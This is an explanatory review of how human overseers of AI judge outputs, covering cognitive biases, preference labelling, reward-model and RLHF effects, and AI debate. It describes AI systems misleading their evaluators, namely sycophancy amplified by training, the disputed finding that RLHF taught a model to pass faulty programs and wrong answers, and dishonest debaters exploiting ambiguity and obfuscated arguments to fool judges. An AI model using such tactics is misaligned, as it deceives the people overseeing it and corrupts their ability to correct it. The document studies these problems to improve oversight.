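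None of these experiments involved rating AI output, so applying them to rating guidelines is an untested inference. Labellers have no reason to set their opinions aside if a guideline asks only which answer is "better", but they do if it asks them to mark whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whatever they think of the conclusion. This instruction would probably help more on factual questions with surprising answers than on questions about abortion or immigration.

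Stanovich and Toplak point out that myside bias can also be rational, as when someone treats evidence against a well-founded belief with extra suspicion. A chemist who reads an AI answer that contradicts basic chemistry should doubt the answer more than the chemistry. The bias does harm when the belief is wrong, or when the overseer has to judge something else, such as the quality of an argument.

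### The open-mindedness paradox

Like cognitive ability, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) doesn't predict who avoids myside bias, even though AOT scores help to predict performance on most rationality tests, as described earlier. Stanovich and Toplak review a series of studies behind this finding. In one, researchers measured the bias both in the arguments people produced and in how they weighed evidence, then correlated both measures with AOT and need for cognition. None of the four correlations was significant.

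One study of climate change found that liberals and conservatives who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) disagreed more than those who scored low, the opposite of what researchers expected. Later studies didn't reproduce that result, but they didn't find that high scorers disagreed less, either. Conservatives tend to score somewhat lower on AOT than liberals, yet they show no more myside bias.

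The distinction between testable beliefs and convictions may explain part of this. In the Linda problem, many people sense a conflict between the description and the logic, and an open-minded person may stop to examine it. Someone who reads a good argument for their own side may sense no conflict. Jonathan Baron, the psychologist who first described AOT, similarly suggests that the questionnaire measures which standards of thinking people endorse. They may follow those standards on most subjects but not on the few where they feel strongly.

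People who show strong myside bias on one issue don't tend to show it on others, but some beliefs reliably provoke more of it than others. There may therefore be no general trait of fairness for a questionnaire to measure, which would make the paradox less surprising. A developer would learn more by finding out which topics bias overseers than by looking for overseers who are never biased.

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) may also protect less against other biases than earlier findings suggest. Mandel and colleagues tested six biases and found that only outcome bias was smaller in people with higher AOT scores. They found no such link for belief bias, though Stanovich and Toplak report one. Mandel and colleagues used an eight-statement questionnaire and only one pair of task versions for each bias, so they could easily have missed modest effects.

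### Seeing bias in other people

Research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others, suggests that overseers may not know when they are biased. In two experiments with 1,057 people in total, Mandel and colleagues described biases and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they themselves and the average survey respondent showed each one. On average, participants rated themselves 4.20 and others 4.73 in the first experiment, and 4.36 and 4.84 in the second. The blind spot appeared for every bias in both experiments.

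People with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of .20 in each experiment. Higher AOT scores also went with larger blind spots, with correlations of .16 and .19. The second experiment measured six biases directly to test whether abler people see themselves as less biased because they really are. People with larger blind spots were less biased on only one of the six, the halo effect, which is the tendency to let one good quality colour everything else.

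The correlation also came from a different source in each experiment. In the first, people with higher cognitive ability rated themselves as less biased. In the second, their self-ratings were similar to other participants' self-ratings, but they rated other people as more biased.

The blind spot may come partly from how researchers ask about it, so it may be less of a delusion than it looks. Participants first read that people in general show a bias. It is natural for them to conclude that the average respondent shows it, but they learn less about themselves from it. Consistent with this, 74.4% of participants in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while 49.6% rated themselves above it. Mandel and colleagues think this explains the results better than the alternatives they tested. But people's ratings of themselves still had little relation to how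 biased they were, so even a clever overseer's assurance that they weren't swayed is poor evidence.

### How far to trust the missing links

Many of the studies that found no link with ability tested university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. This shrinks correlations. If a correlation is r in the whole population, and the spread of ability among students is only a fraction u of the usual spread, the correlation among students will be roughly

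r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If ability and a bias correlate at r = .30 in the general population, the correlation falls to about .19 among students whose standard deviation in ability is 0.6 times the population's (u = 0.6), and a small sample can easily miss it. Stanovich, West and Toplak acknowledge this problem, but reply that several of their correlations were zero and that some relation ought to have appeared even among students. Mandel and colleagues tested a broader group of adults and found that ability reduced anchoring, as one would expect if the narrow range of ability among students had hidden a link.

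Unreliable measurement also shrinks correlations. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently a test ranks people. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reviews attempts to give people a single bias score by adding up their results on many tasks, with one question for each task. In one case the score drew on 15 tasks and had a reliability of .48. In another, two versions of a 13-task test had reliabilities of .37 and .23. The correlation that researchers observe is then roughly

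true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

If the true correlation between ability and bias were .50 and the ability test had a reliability of .90, researchers would observe a correlation of only about .23 using a bias score with a reliability of .23. They would observe about .33 if the bias score's reliability were .48, and about .40 if it were .70.

Questions that look equivalent may also measure different things. For each of seven biases, *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel et al., 2015) collected three tasks that other researchers had used interchangeably and randomly divided them among three questionnaires. Berthet's review concludes that using one question per bias makes such parallel versions hard to compare.

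Teovanović and colleagues used several questions for each of seven biases and got reliabilities above .70 for all except hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along. Even with these better tests, ability is only moderately related to bias, and the biases are only weakly related to one another. So bad measurement probably explains only some of the missing correlations. The weak relations among biases also suggest that total scores are unreliable partly because they combine things that have little in common, and not only because of noise.

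*Overemphasized "g"* draws a stricter conclusion from the same weakness, arguing that measures of bias should meet the standards of intelligence tests, including reliability and high correlations with one another, before anyone calls rationality a separate trait from intelligence. That is a fair objection to talk of a "rationality quotient". It matters less to a developer, who wants to know whether more able overseers will resist a particular bias and doesn't need the biases to form a single trait.

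Studies that show each person only one version produce no personal scores, so they avoid the problem of unreliable ones. However, they have difficulty detecting whether the gap between versions differs with ability. In Mandel and colleagues' experiment, for example, the conjunction effect averaged 0.56 standard deviations across 404 people. By a rough calculation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a link with ability only if the effect was more than twice as strong in the less able half as in the more able half. It could easily have missed a smaller but still useful benefit of ability.

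### Whether numerate people polarise more

Some researchers have gone further and argued that ability makes bias worse on political subjects. Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed this idea, known as "motivated numeracy", and tested it with a table of numbers that was easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
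|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (84%), so the cities with gun control did better. A hasty reader sees only that 223 is more than 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime.

Kahan and colleagues randomly varied which policy the data supported. Numerate people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics or when the table was about a skin cream. Their advantage disappeared when the right answer went against their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skill to defend their side. If overseers did the same, recruiting numerate ones could make verdicts on political topics more partisan.

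The finding has not replicated well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The count depends on how one defines success. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) reported reproducing the effect in 746 Western Europeans with data on immigration, but found no greater polarisation among numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues class this study as a failure and *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed.

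Kahan and one of his co-authors replied to the early failures that a fair test needs a large sample of typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues ran such a test with 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was suitable. Participants saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

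Numerate people were more accurate, and by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, less numerate people were 19 percentage points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for more numerate people. This pattern leaned the opposite way from Kahan's result, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that numeracy reduces partisanship on guns.

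Across all five topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political side. Most of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the facts. The study therefore supports the pattern from the myside experiments, in which ability makes people more accurate without removing their bias toward their own side. It gives no reason to expect numerate overseers to be more partisan than others.

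### Telling true claims from false ones

AOT predicts belief in dubious claims better than it predicts fairness to the other side. Stanovich and Toplak report that more open-minded people were less superstitious, with correlations of −.44 among university students and −.59 among online workers. Correlations with belief in conspiracy theories are usually weaker. They ranged from −.26 to −.34 in student samples and reached −.48 among online workers, but one study that used different scales found only −.07. The correlations may be stronger among online workers because students differ less from one another. Many AI labellers come from the same kind of online workforce.

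Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted who held mistaken beliefs about COVID-19 much better than the cognitive reflection test (CRT) did. It was also better at predicting who could tell true claims about vaccination from false ones.

That last result matters more for oversight, because an overseer has to accept true claims as well as reject false ones. Someone who rejects 80% of everything they read will reject 80% of false claims and do well on a questionnaire about conspiracy theories. But they will also reject 80% of true claims, so on an even mixture they will be right half the time. Researchers measure discernment by subtracting the share of false claims a person accepts from the share of true claims they accept, which in this case gives 20% minus 20%, or zero. A low score for conspiracy belief therefore can't show by itself that someone would be a good judge of AI answers, most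 of which may be true.

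## What preference labelling requires of the labeller

A preference labeller has to do more than tell true claims from false ones. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Answer A is that normal doses are fine, written confidently and at length under neat headings. Answer B is a one-sentence warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make several common blood pressure tablets less effective, followed by a question about which tablets the user takes. B is better, because A could lead someone to damage their kidneys. To see this, a labeller has to do several things, often within a few minutes.

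| Demand | In the ibuprofen example | What it mainly calls on |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | See that the answer depends on which tablets the user takes | Verbal ability, some knowledge |
| Check the facts | Know, or look up, how ibuprofen affects blood pressure | Knowledge, or the effort to search |
| Notice omissions | Realise that A has no warning about the kidneys | Knowledge |
| Discount length and tone | Give A no credit for its headings and confidence | Thinking disposition |
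| Apply the guidelines | Decide whether accuracy outranks helpfulness here | Working memory, practice with the guidelines |
| Know when one can't tell | Skip the pair or mark a tie instead of guessing | Thinking disposition, calibration |

The last column is an inference from the nature of the work, because the main labelling studies didn't give labellers reasoning tests.

Intelligence alone helps least with omissions, because nothing in the text points to them. A brilliant labeller who doesn't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys has no reason to look for a warning about it. They could find out by searching, but only if something made them suspicious.

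Guidelines can require more reasoning than one might expect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces some of the instructions that OpenAI gave to people evaluating InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In most cases, they had to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher, unless the other answer was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. A labeller had to make three judgements and remember that all three conditions must hold. The ibuprofen example fails the last condition because it concerns medicine, so the labeller should rank B higher even if they find A much more helpful.

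Effort matters too, because labellers don't always read everything. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 online workers to compare 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. The workers tended to skip the later parts of answers, where they could miss an error or a qualification. The workers went back to the user's question in 26.1% of trials, to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4%, and to the one they rejected in 25.4%.

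Labellers who re-read answers agreed with one another more, but this is only a correlation. Agreement was lower when reading times were long, probably because people spend longer on pairs they find hard to decide. Close reading doesn't guarantee good judgement. One labeller, comparing suggestions for flavouring beef patties, spent a long time on a remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose the answer containing that remark.

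Comparing answers A and B side by side doesn't protect the labeller from the influence of wording the way seeing both wordings of a framing problem does. The answers differ in content as well as style, so the labeller never sees A's advice in B's plain wording.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Unlike the ibuprofen question, the question of which of two poems about autumn is better has no right answer, so two labellers can disagree about it without either being mistaken. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) acknowledged that many comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two texts are similar.

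The correct label can also depend on the instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeller who used the same reasoning both times and chose the more helpful but less accurate of two answers could be right under the first instruction and wrong under the second.

Agreement figures therefore combine mistakes with legitimate differences. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Suppose that every pair had a right answer and that labellers made independent errors. If each labeller is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

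p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726,

which makes p about 0.84. Now suppose that 30% of the pairs are matters of taste on which people split evenly. The same agreement rate then implies that labellers are right about 90% of the time on the rest. Shared errors would push the estimate the other way.

Labellers often disagree clearly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five labellers each. The labellers disagreed on 24% of the pairs, even leaving out cases where they had no more than slight preferences.

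Agreement between labellers can depend more on the material than on the people labelling it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a small group of German speakers labelled TikTok content for hate speech. Any two of them agreed on 56% to 69% of items about contested topics, and on over 90% of clear-cut ones.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, found that labellers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time on average, and that leaving out those who agreed least did not help. The researchers thought that much of the noise came from difficult, subjective comparisons. On a subset of the data, the majority of three labels agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one label. If errors had been independent and all pairs equally hard, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time. So either labellers sometimes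 differed from the researchers in the same way, or some pairs were much harder than others.

### How surface appeal enters the reward model

On questions that do have a right answer, the damage depends on whether labellers' errors lean in one direction. Let q be how much better A truly is than B, and let s be how much more appealing A is on the surface, for example because it is longer or more confident. If labellers give surface appeal a weight of b, then

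P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + b × s)).

Suppose the ibuprofen answer A is worse by 0.5 (q = −0.5) but better on the surface by 1 (s = 1). Labellers who ignored the surface (b = 0) would prefer A about 38% of the time. With b = 0.2, this would rise to about 43%, so most would still choose the better answer. With b = 0.8, it would rise to about 57%, so most would choose the worse one.

By collecting more labels, the developer can estimate more precisely how often labellers prefer A, but will still be wrong about which answer is better. With b = 0.8, a hundred labels would give an estimate of 57%, plus or minus about ten percentage points, and ten thousand would give 57%, plus or minus one.

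The reward model fits these choices by scoring A 0.3 points above B. It would do the same if A really were better by 0.3 and labellers had no bias, so a developer can't detect the bias from the choices alone. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, mentions this difficulty. It lists length, confidence and emojis as possible influences on users' votes but doesn't measure their effect.

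Training can then turn a narrow preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of training in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that the AI system was equally likely to give answers like A and B at first, and that β is 5. A lead of 0.3 points makes A about 4.5 times as likely as B, so the system now gives the worse answer 82% of the time. Had the labellers' bias been 0.2, A would have trailed by 0.3 points and its share would have fallen to 18%.

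Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They proved that under weak optimisation pressure, sycophancy increases when the reward model gives higher average scores to answers that agree with such beliefs than to answers that correct them. Training amplifies a bias already in the labels, but has little effect if the system almost never gives sycophantic answers to begin with. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement. A developer can subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, but has to know about the bias first.

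The formula also assumes that labellers perceive the whole difference in quality. A labeller who knows nothing about drug interactions may perceive only a fifth of it, or −0.1 instead of −0.5. Even a small bias of 0.2 is then enough to make them prefer A about 52% of the time. So greater ability and knowledge could improve labels by helping labellers see more of the real difference, even if their bias towards confident prose stayed the same.

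### Confident wording and other cues

The best direct evidence on tone comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had several AI models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models to sound uncertain or authoritative, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowd workers marked factual errors without seeing these instructions, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

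| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers found fewer. The crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in uncertain answers, but at only about a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they checked only 300 of the 1,500 answers, or about 60 for each of the five styles (two of which varied the complexity of the language). Each figure therefore rests on roughly 6 to 14 errors, though the gap for authoritative answers is still too large to put down to chance. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find when they checked the answers.

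Inattention explains little of this. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues checked attention by including some answers written for a different request, and crowd workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. The workers also marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. This looks like a reverse halo effect, in which one obvious flaw lowers the ratings of unrelated qualities.

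The crowd workers may have lacked time more than ability. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence per pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, 60 pence covers less than three minutes to check both answers and go through a list of possible errors.

A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to avoid refusals much more strongly than falsehoods. When people checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected the errors more closely. Stanovich and colleagues expect warnings to have a similar effect.

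Later studies found similar gaps between detailed and overall judgements. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a human's and an AI system's comments on passages of text. They agreed with both about equally often on individual sentences, but 43.9% preferred the AI overall and 23.4% preferred the human. The researchers attribute this to the AI's style and structure. Preferring the AI for those reasons needn't be a mistake, since clear formatting is useful, but a developer who used the overall preference to judge which comments were more accurate would draw the wrong conclusion.

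Labels that show who wrote a text can also distract people from its content. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that such labels biased people's judgements of fallacious arguments more than language models'. Participants preferred comments credited to a human, with or without AI help, and ranked comments with no named source last. This bias is unusually easy to remove from preference labelling, because the developer can hide the source.

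An answer's agreement with the user is harder to hide. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that labellers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Some labellers may have been rewarding tact, or guessing what the user would like. The reward model can't distinguish these motives from a belief that the user was right.

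Expertise may not remove these habits. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three academic researchers evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Some questions in the last round were about things that didn't exist, including an "AI & Democracy Summit" that one chatbot described in detail. The study can't show how common these problems are, because it had only three evaluators. It also can't show that denser tasks caused the greater reliance on surface cues, because the rating form changed each round.

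### Whether training on approval misleads evaluators

The experiment by Wen and colleagues seemed to show the whole process by which training for human approval produces a system that misleads its evaluators. As in the reading task, evaluators became less accurate in the programming task, where their error rate rose from 31.3% before the model's training to 45.7% after it. The share of faulty programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions.

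Nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the 35 readers made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people did not cause the increase. The programmers did not try less hard either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

However, the training set-up had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that, in the reading task, it cut each story to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the stories. This set-up could train the model to give convincing answers but could hardly train it to give correct ones.

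When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward rising while accuracy fell. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test what difference this made.

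The human results still matter because evaluators in the reading task approved most of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever had led the model to write them that way. But the experiment no longer strongly supports the claim that ordinary training on human approval produces such a model. That claim now rests more on theory and on incidents in deployed products. Chandna and colleagues accept both, though they note that the incidents came from training on feedback from users, not hired labellers.

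The experiment also can't show whether more capable evaluators would have resisted. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and Python programmers, and they list the lack of evaluators with varying capabilities as a limitation.

### What screening selects for

Developers screen labellers, but usually for qualities other than reasoning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. It looked for people who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, with a cut-off score of 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Ranking answers as the researchers did must take some reasoning, but OpenAI's listed criteria did not include a separate reasoning test.

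This screening didn't visibly increase agreement. A second, unscreened group of labellers agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, slightly more than the screened group's 72.6%. OpenAI mainly wanted people who were alert to harmful content, so the result doesn't mean that the screening failed. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 17 had a bachelor's or master's degree, and differences in ability would be harder to detect in such a well-educated group.

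Other screening tests catch carelessness. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well AI systems follow instructions, researchers recruited 16 labellers from 50 candidates, all with degrees. Candidates had to judge at least nine out of ten pairs correctly, but the researchers had chosen pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart, so passing didn't show that a candidate would notice a subtle error. On the real comparisons, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task.

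Comparisons between crowd workers and experts suggest that specialised knowledge matters for some tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) measured agreement between the two groups using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. The median was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement, and crowd workers gave higher ratings than experts. The researchers suggest that crowd workers lacked training in the theories behind the rating scales. If so, they were missing mindware that a course could supply.

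In the hate speech study, where the task needed less theory, an expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of 120 sampled items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. But the crowd workers had also passed a qualification stage, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

AI systems sometimes come closer to the human consensus than individual crowd workers do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers rated 900 answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32 between each worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 model and the human average. The researchers read some of the cases where the model and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with the model. They suspected that the workers knew too little about the subject or spent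 too little time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) likewise found that, when classifying texts, crowd workers agreed less with other human coders than language models did.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy when people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Workers who didn't expect to come top had little reason to try harder, so if the problem is effort, a bonus for each correct verdict might work better.

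None of these comparisons separates reasoning ability from knowledge, time and motivation. Researchers could isolate it by giving labellers pairs of answers with identical content, one in confident prose and one in plain prose, and checking whether those with higher reasoning scores chose the confident version less often. By the formula above, a labeller with b = 0.8 would choose the confident version about 69% of the time, and one with b = 0.2 about 55%. Each labeller would have to judge roughly 185 pairs to give researchers an 80% chance of telling those two labellers apart.

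## What debate judging requires of the judge

In a debate, a second AI system earns a reward for pointing out what an answer leaves out, such as the kidney warning in the ibuprofen example. The judge only has to decide whether the criticism is right, so judging a debate might take less knowledge and ability than labelling answers, and much less than answering the question without help.

Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good. But if an equally strong player answers the move and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score to see who won.

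### How a debate narrows to one point

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for a large AI-written change to a program. One AI debater, Alice, writes the code, and another, Bob, reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is correct. Bob then disputes a single step, which calls a library that he says behaves differently. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the program runs on a different version from the one documented. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

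If Alice is right about the version, the judge has still checked only one fact about a large program. That fact is good evidence that the rest of the program is sound only if Bob looked hard for the worst fault and would have raised it. Debate therefore relies on the debaters to do much of the checking that the judge would otherwise have to do, and it works best when they are equally strong.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how little the judge may have to check. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split the range in two and say how many primes each half contains. Her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges it. The same thing happens in each later round.

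| Alice's disputed claim | How she divides it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 26 primes in 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 11 in 51–100 |
| 11 in 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 5 in 76–100 |
| 5 in 76–100 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 3 in 89–100 |
| 3 in 89–100 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 | 2 in 95–100 |
| 2 in 95–100 | 2 in 95–97, 0 in 98–100 | 2 in 95–97 |
| 2 in 95–97 | 95 is prime, 1 in 96–97 | 95 is prime |

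95 is 5 × 19, so Alice loses. The judge has added six pairs of small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. For primes up to a trillion, the debate would take only about 40 rounds, because each round halves the range. If Alice had given the right total at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues generalised this example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system gives it an answer with evidence, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku.

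A debate in which the number of turns also grows polynomially takes the judge much further, to a class of problems called PSPACE. This contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. In such a debate, Alice can win if

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

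Here q is the question, Alice chooses the odd-numbered statements, Bob chooses the even-numbered ones, and H is the judge's verdict, where 1 means Alice is right.

The result assumes a great deal about the judge. By the theorem, each problem in PSPACE has a judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for every judge, and developers can't design a person to suit the problem. The judge in the theorem is also an algorithm that applies its procedure without mistakes and has no opinions about the answer. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

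Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise AI systems that solve PSPACE problems, but argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, since a winning honest strategy is of little use if training can't find it.

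### The threshold hypothesis

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggest that debate may act as an amplifier when the judges are fallible humans. Strong judges would reason better with the debaters' help than they could alone, while weak judges' biases would get worse.

Suppose two judges both believe that herbal remedies are always safe. The first changes their mind when a debater shows that a certain herb damages the liver, so debaters trained with this judge learn to present such evidence. The second dismisses the same evidence as drug company propaganda, so the debaters learn to praise herbs and attack drug companies. An AI system trained through debate with the second judge could be more misleading than one trained on that judge's unaided opinions, because it has learned the most persuasive case for those opinions.

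If this picture is right, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability. A developer could then measure the threshold and look for people above it, or train "superjudges", as Irving and Askell hoped.

Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition" and give two reasons why it could be wrong. There could be a wide middle range in which debate helps with some questions and harms others. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Research on myside bias supports the second possibility, since people who are very biased on one issue don't tend to be very biased on others. Someone who judges debates about physics well enough might still judge debates about immigration poorly.

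The threshold may also depend on how strong the debaters are, so a judge who is good enough for one generation of AI systems may not be good enough for the next. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### When a small point is hard to settle

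The case for debate assumes that the last point in dispute is easy to judge. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested this with people standing in for the AI debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over puzzling physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

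The researchers' early debates had few rules and didn't work reliably, even with "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or repeated their most persuasive point. Good judges were not enough because the debates didn't bring the disputed points into the open, so the researchers changed the rules. Each debater had to break their argument into short claims, and the next round dealt with a single objection to one of those claims.

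The stricter rules exposed another problem, ambiguity. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower, "its displacement" would increase, and the tub would overflow. In fact, the water level stays about the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and losing the air hardly changes that weight. But the ice does sink lower, so the claim about displacement is true if "its" refers to the ice alone and false if it refers to the ice and air together.

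The dishonest debater could exploit both meanings. If the opponent challenged the claim that displacement increased, the dishonest debater could say they meant the ice alone. If the opponent challenged the step from displacement to overflowing, the dishonest debater could switch to the ice and air together. Debaters had only 250 characters to make an argument, so the honest one struggled to explain the trick.

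Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the copy knows which part of its argument will be attacked. If the copy answers that "displacement" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step to overflowing. If the copy answers that it means the ice and air together, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy, but human debaters had to imitate the procedure by replaying earlier rounds.

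Debaters can also fail because they don't know what the judge is thinking. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but didn't know about it. The researchers let a judge ask questions in the next debate. Judges therefore need to recognize their own confusion, because the debaters may not be aware of it.

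### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A more serious problem arises when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Their simplest example uses the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them quickly on an ordinary computer.

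Suppose Alice nevertheless argues that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it doesn't contain the factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but he has a one-in-ten chance of picking it. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ranges, and so on. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the false claim every time is one in a million, and the judge nearly always finds that Alice's last claim is true.

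Barnes and Christiano also give a method of arguing for almost any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. Alice can split each assertion in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which only one is false, and nobody, including Alice, knows which.

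The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments may also have many steps, any of which could ruin the conclusion if it were wrong. A dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would deceive judges for long, since an honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. A smarter judge would do little better, because the judge sees only the few steps the debaters bring up.

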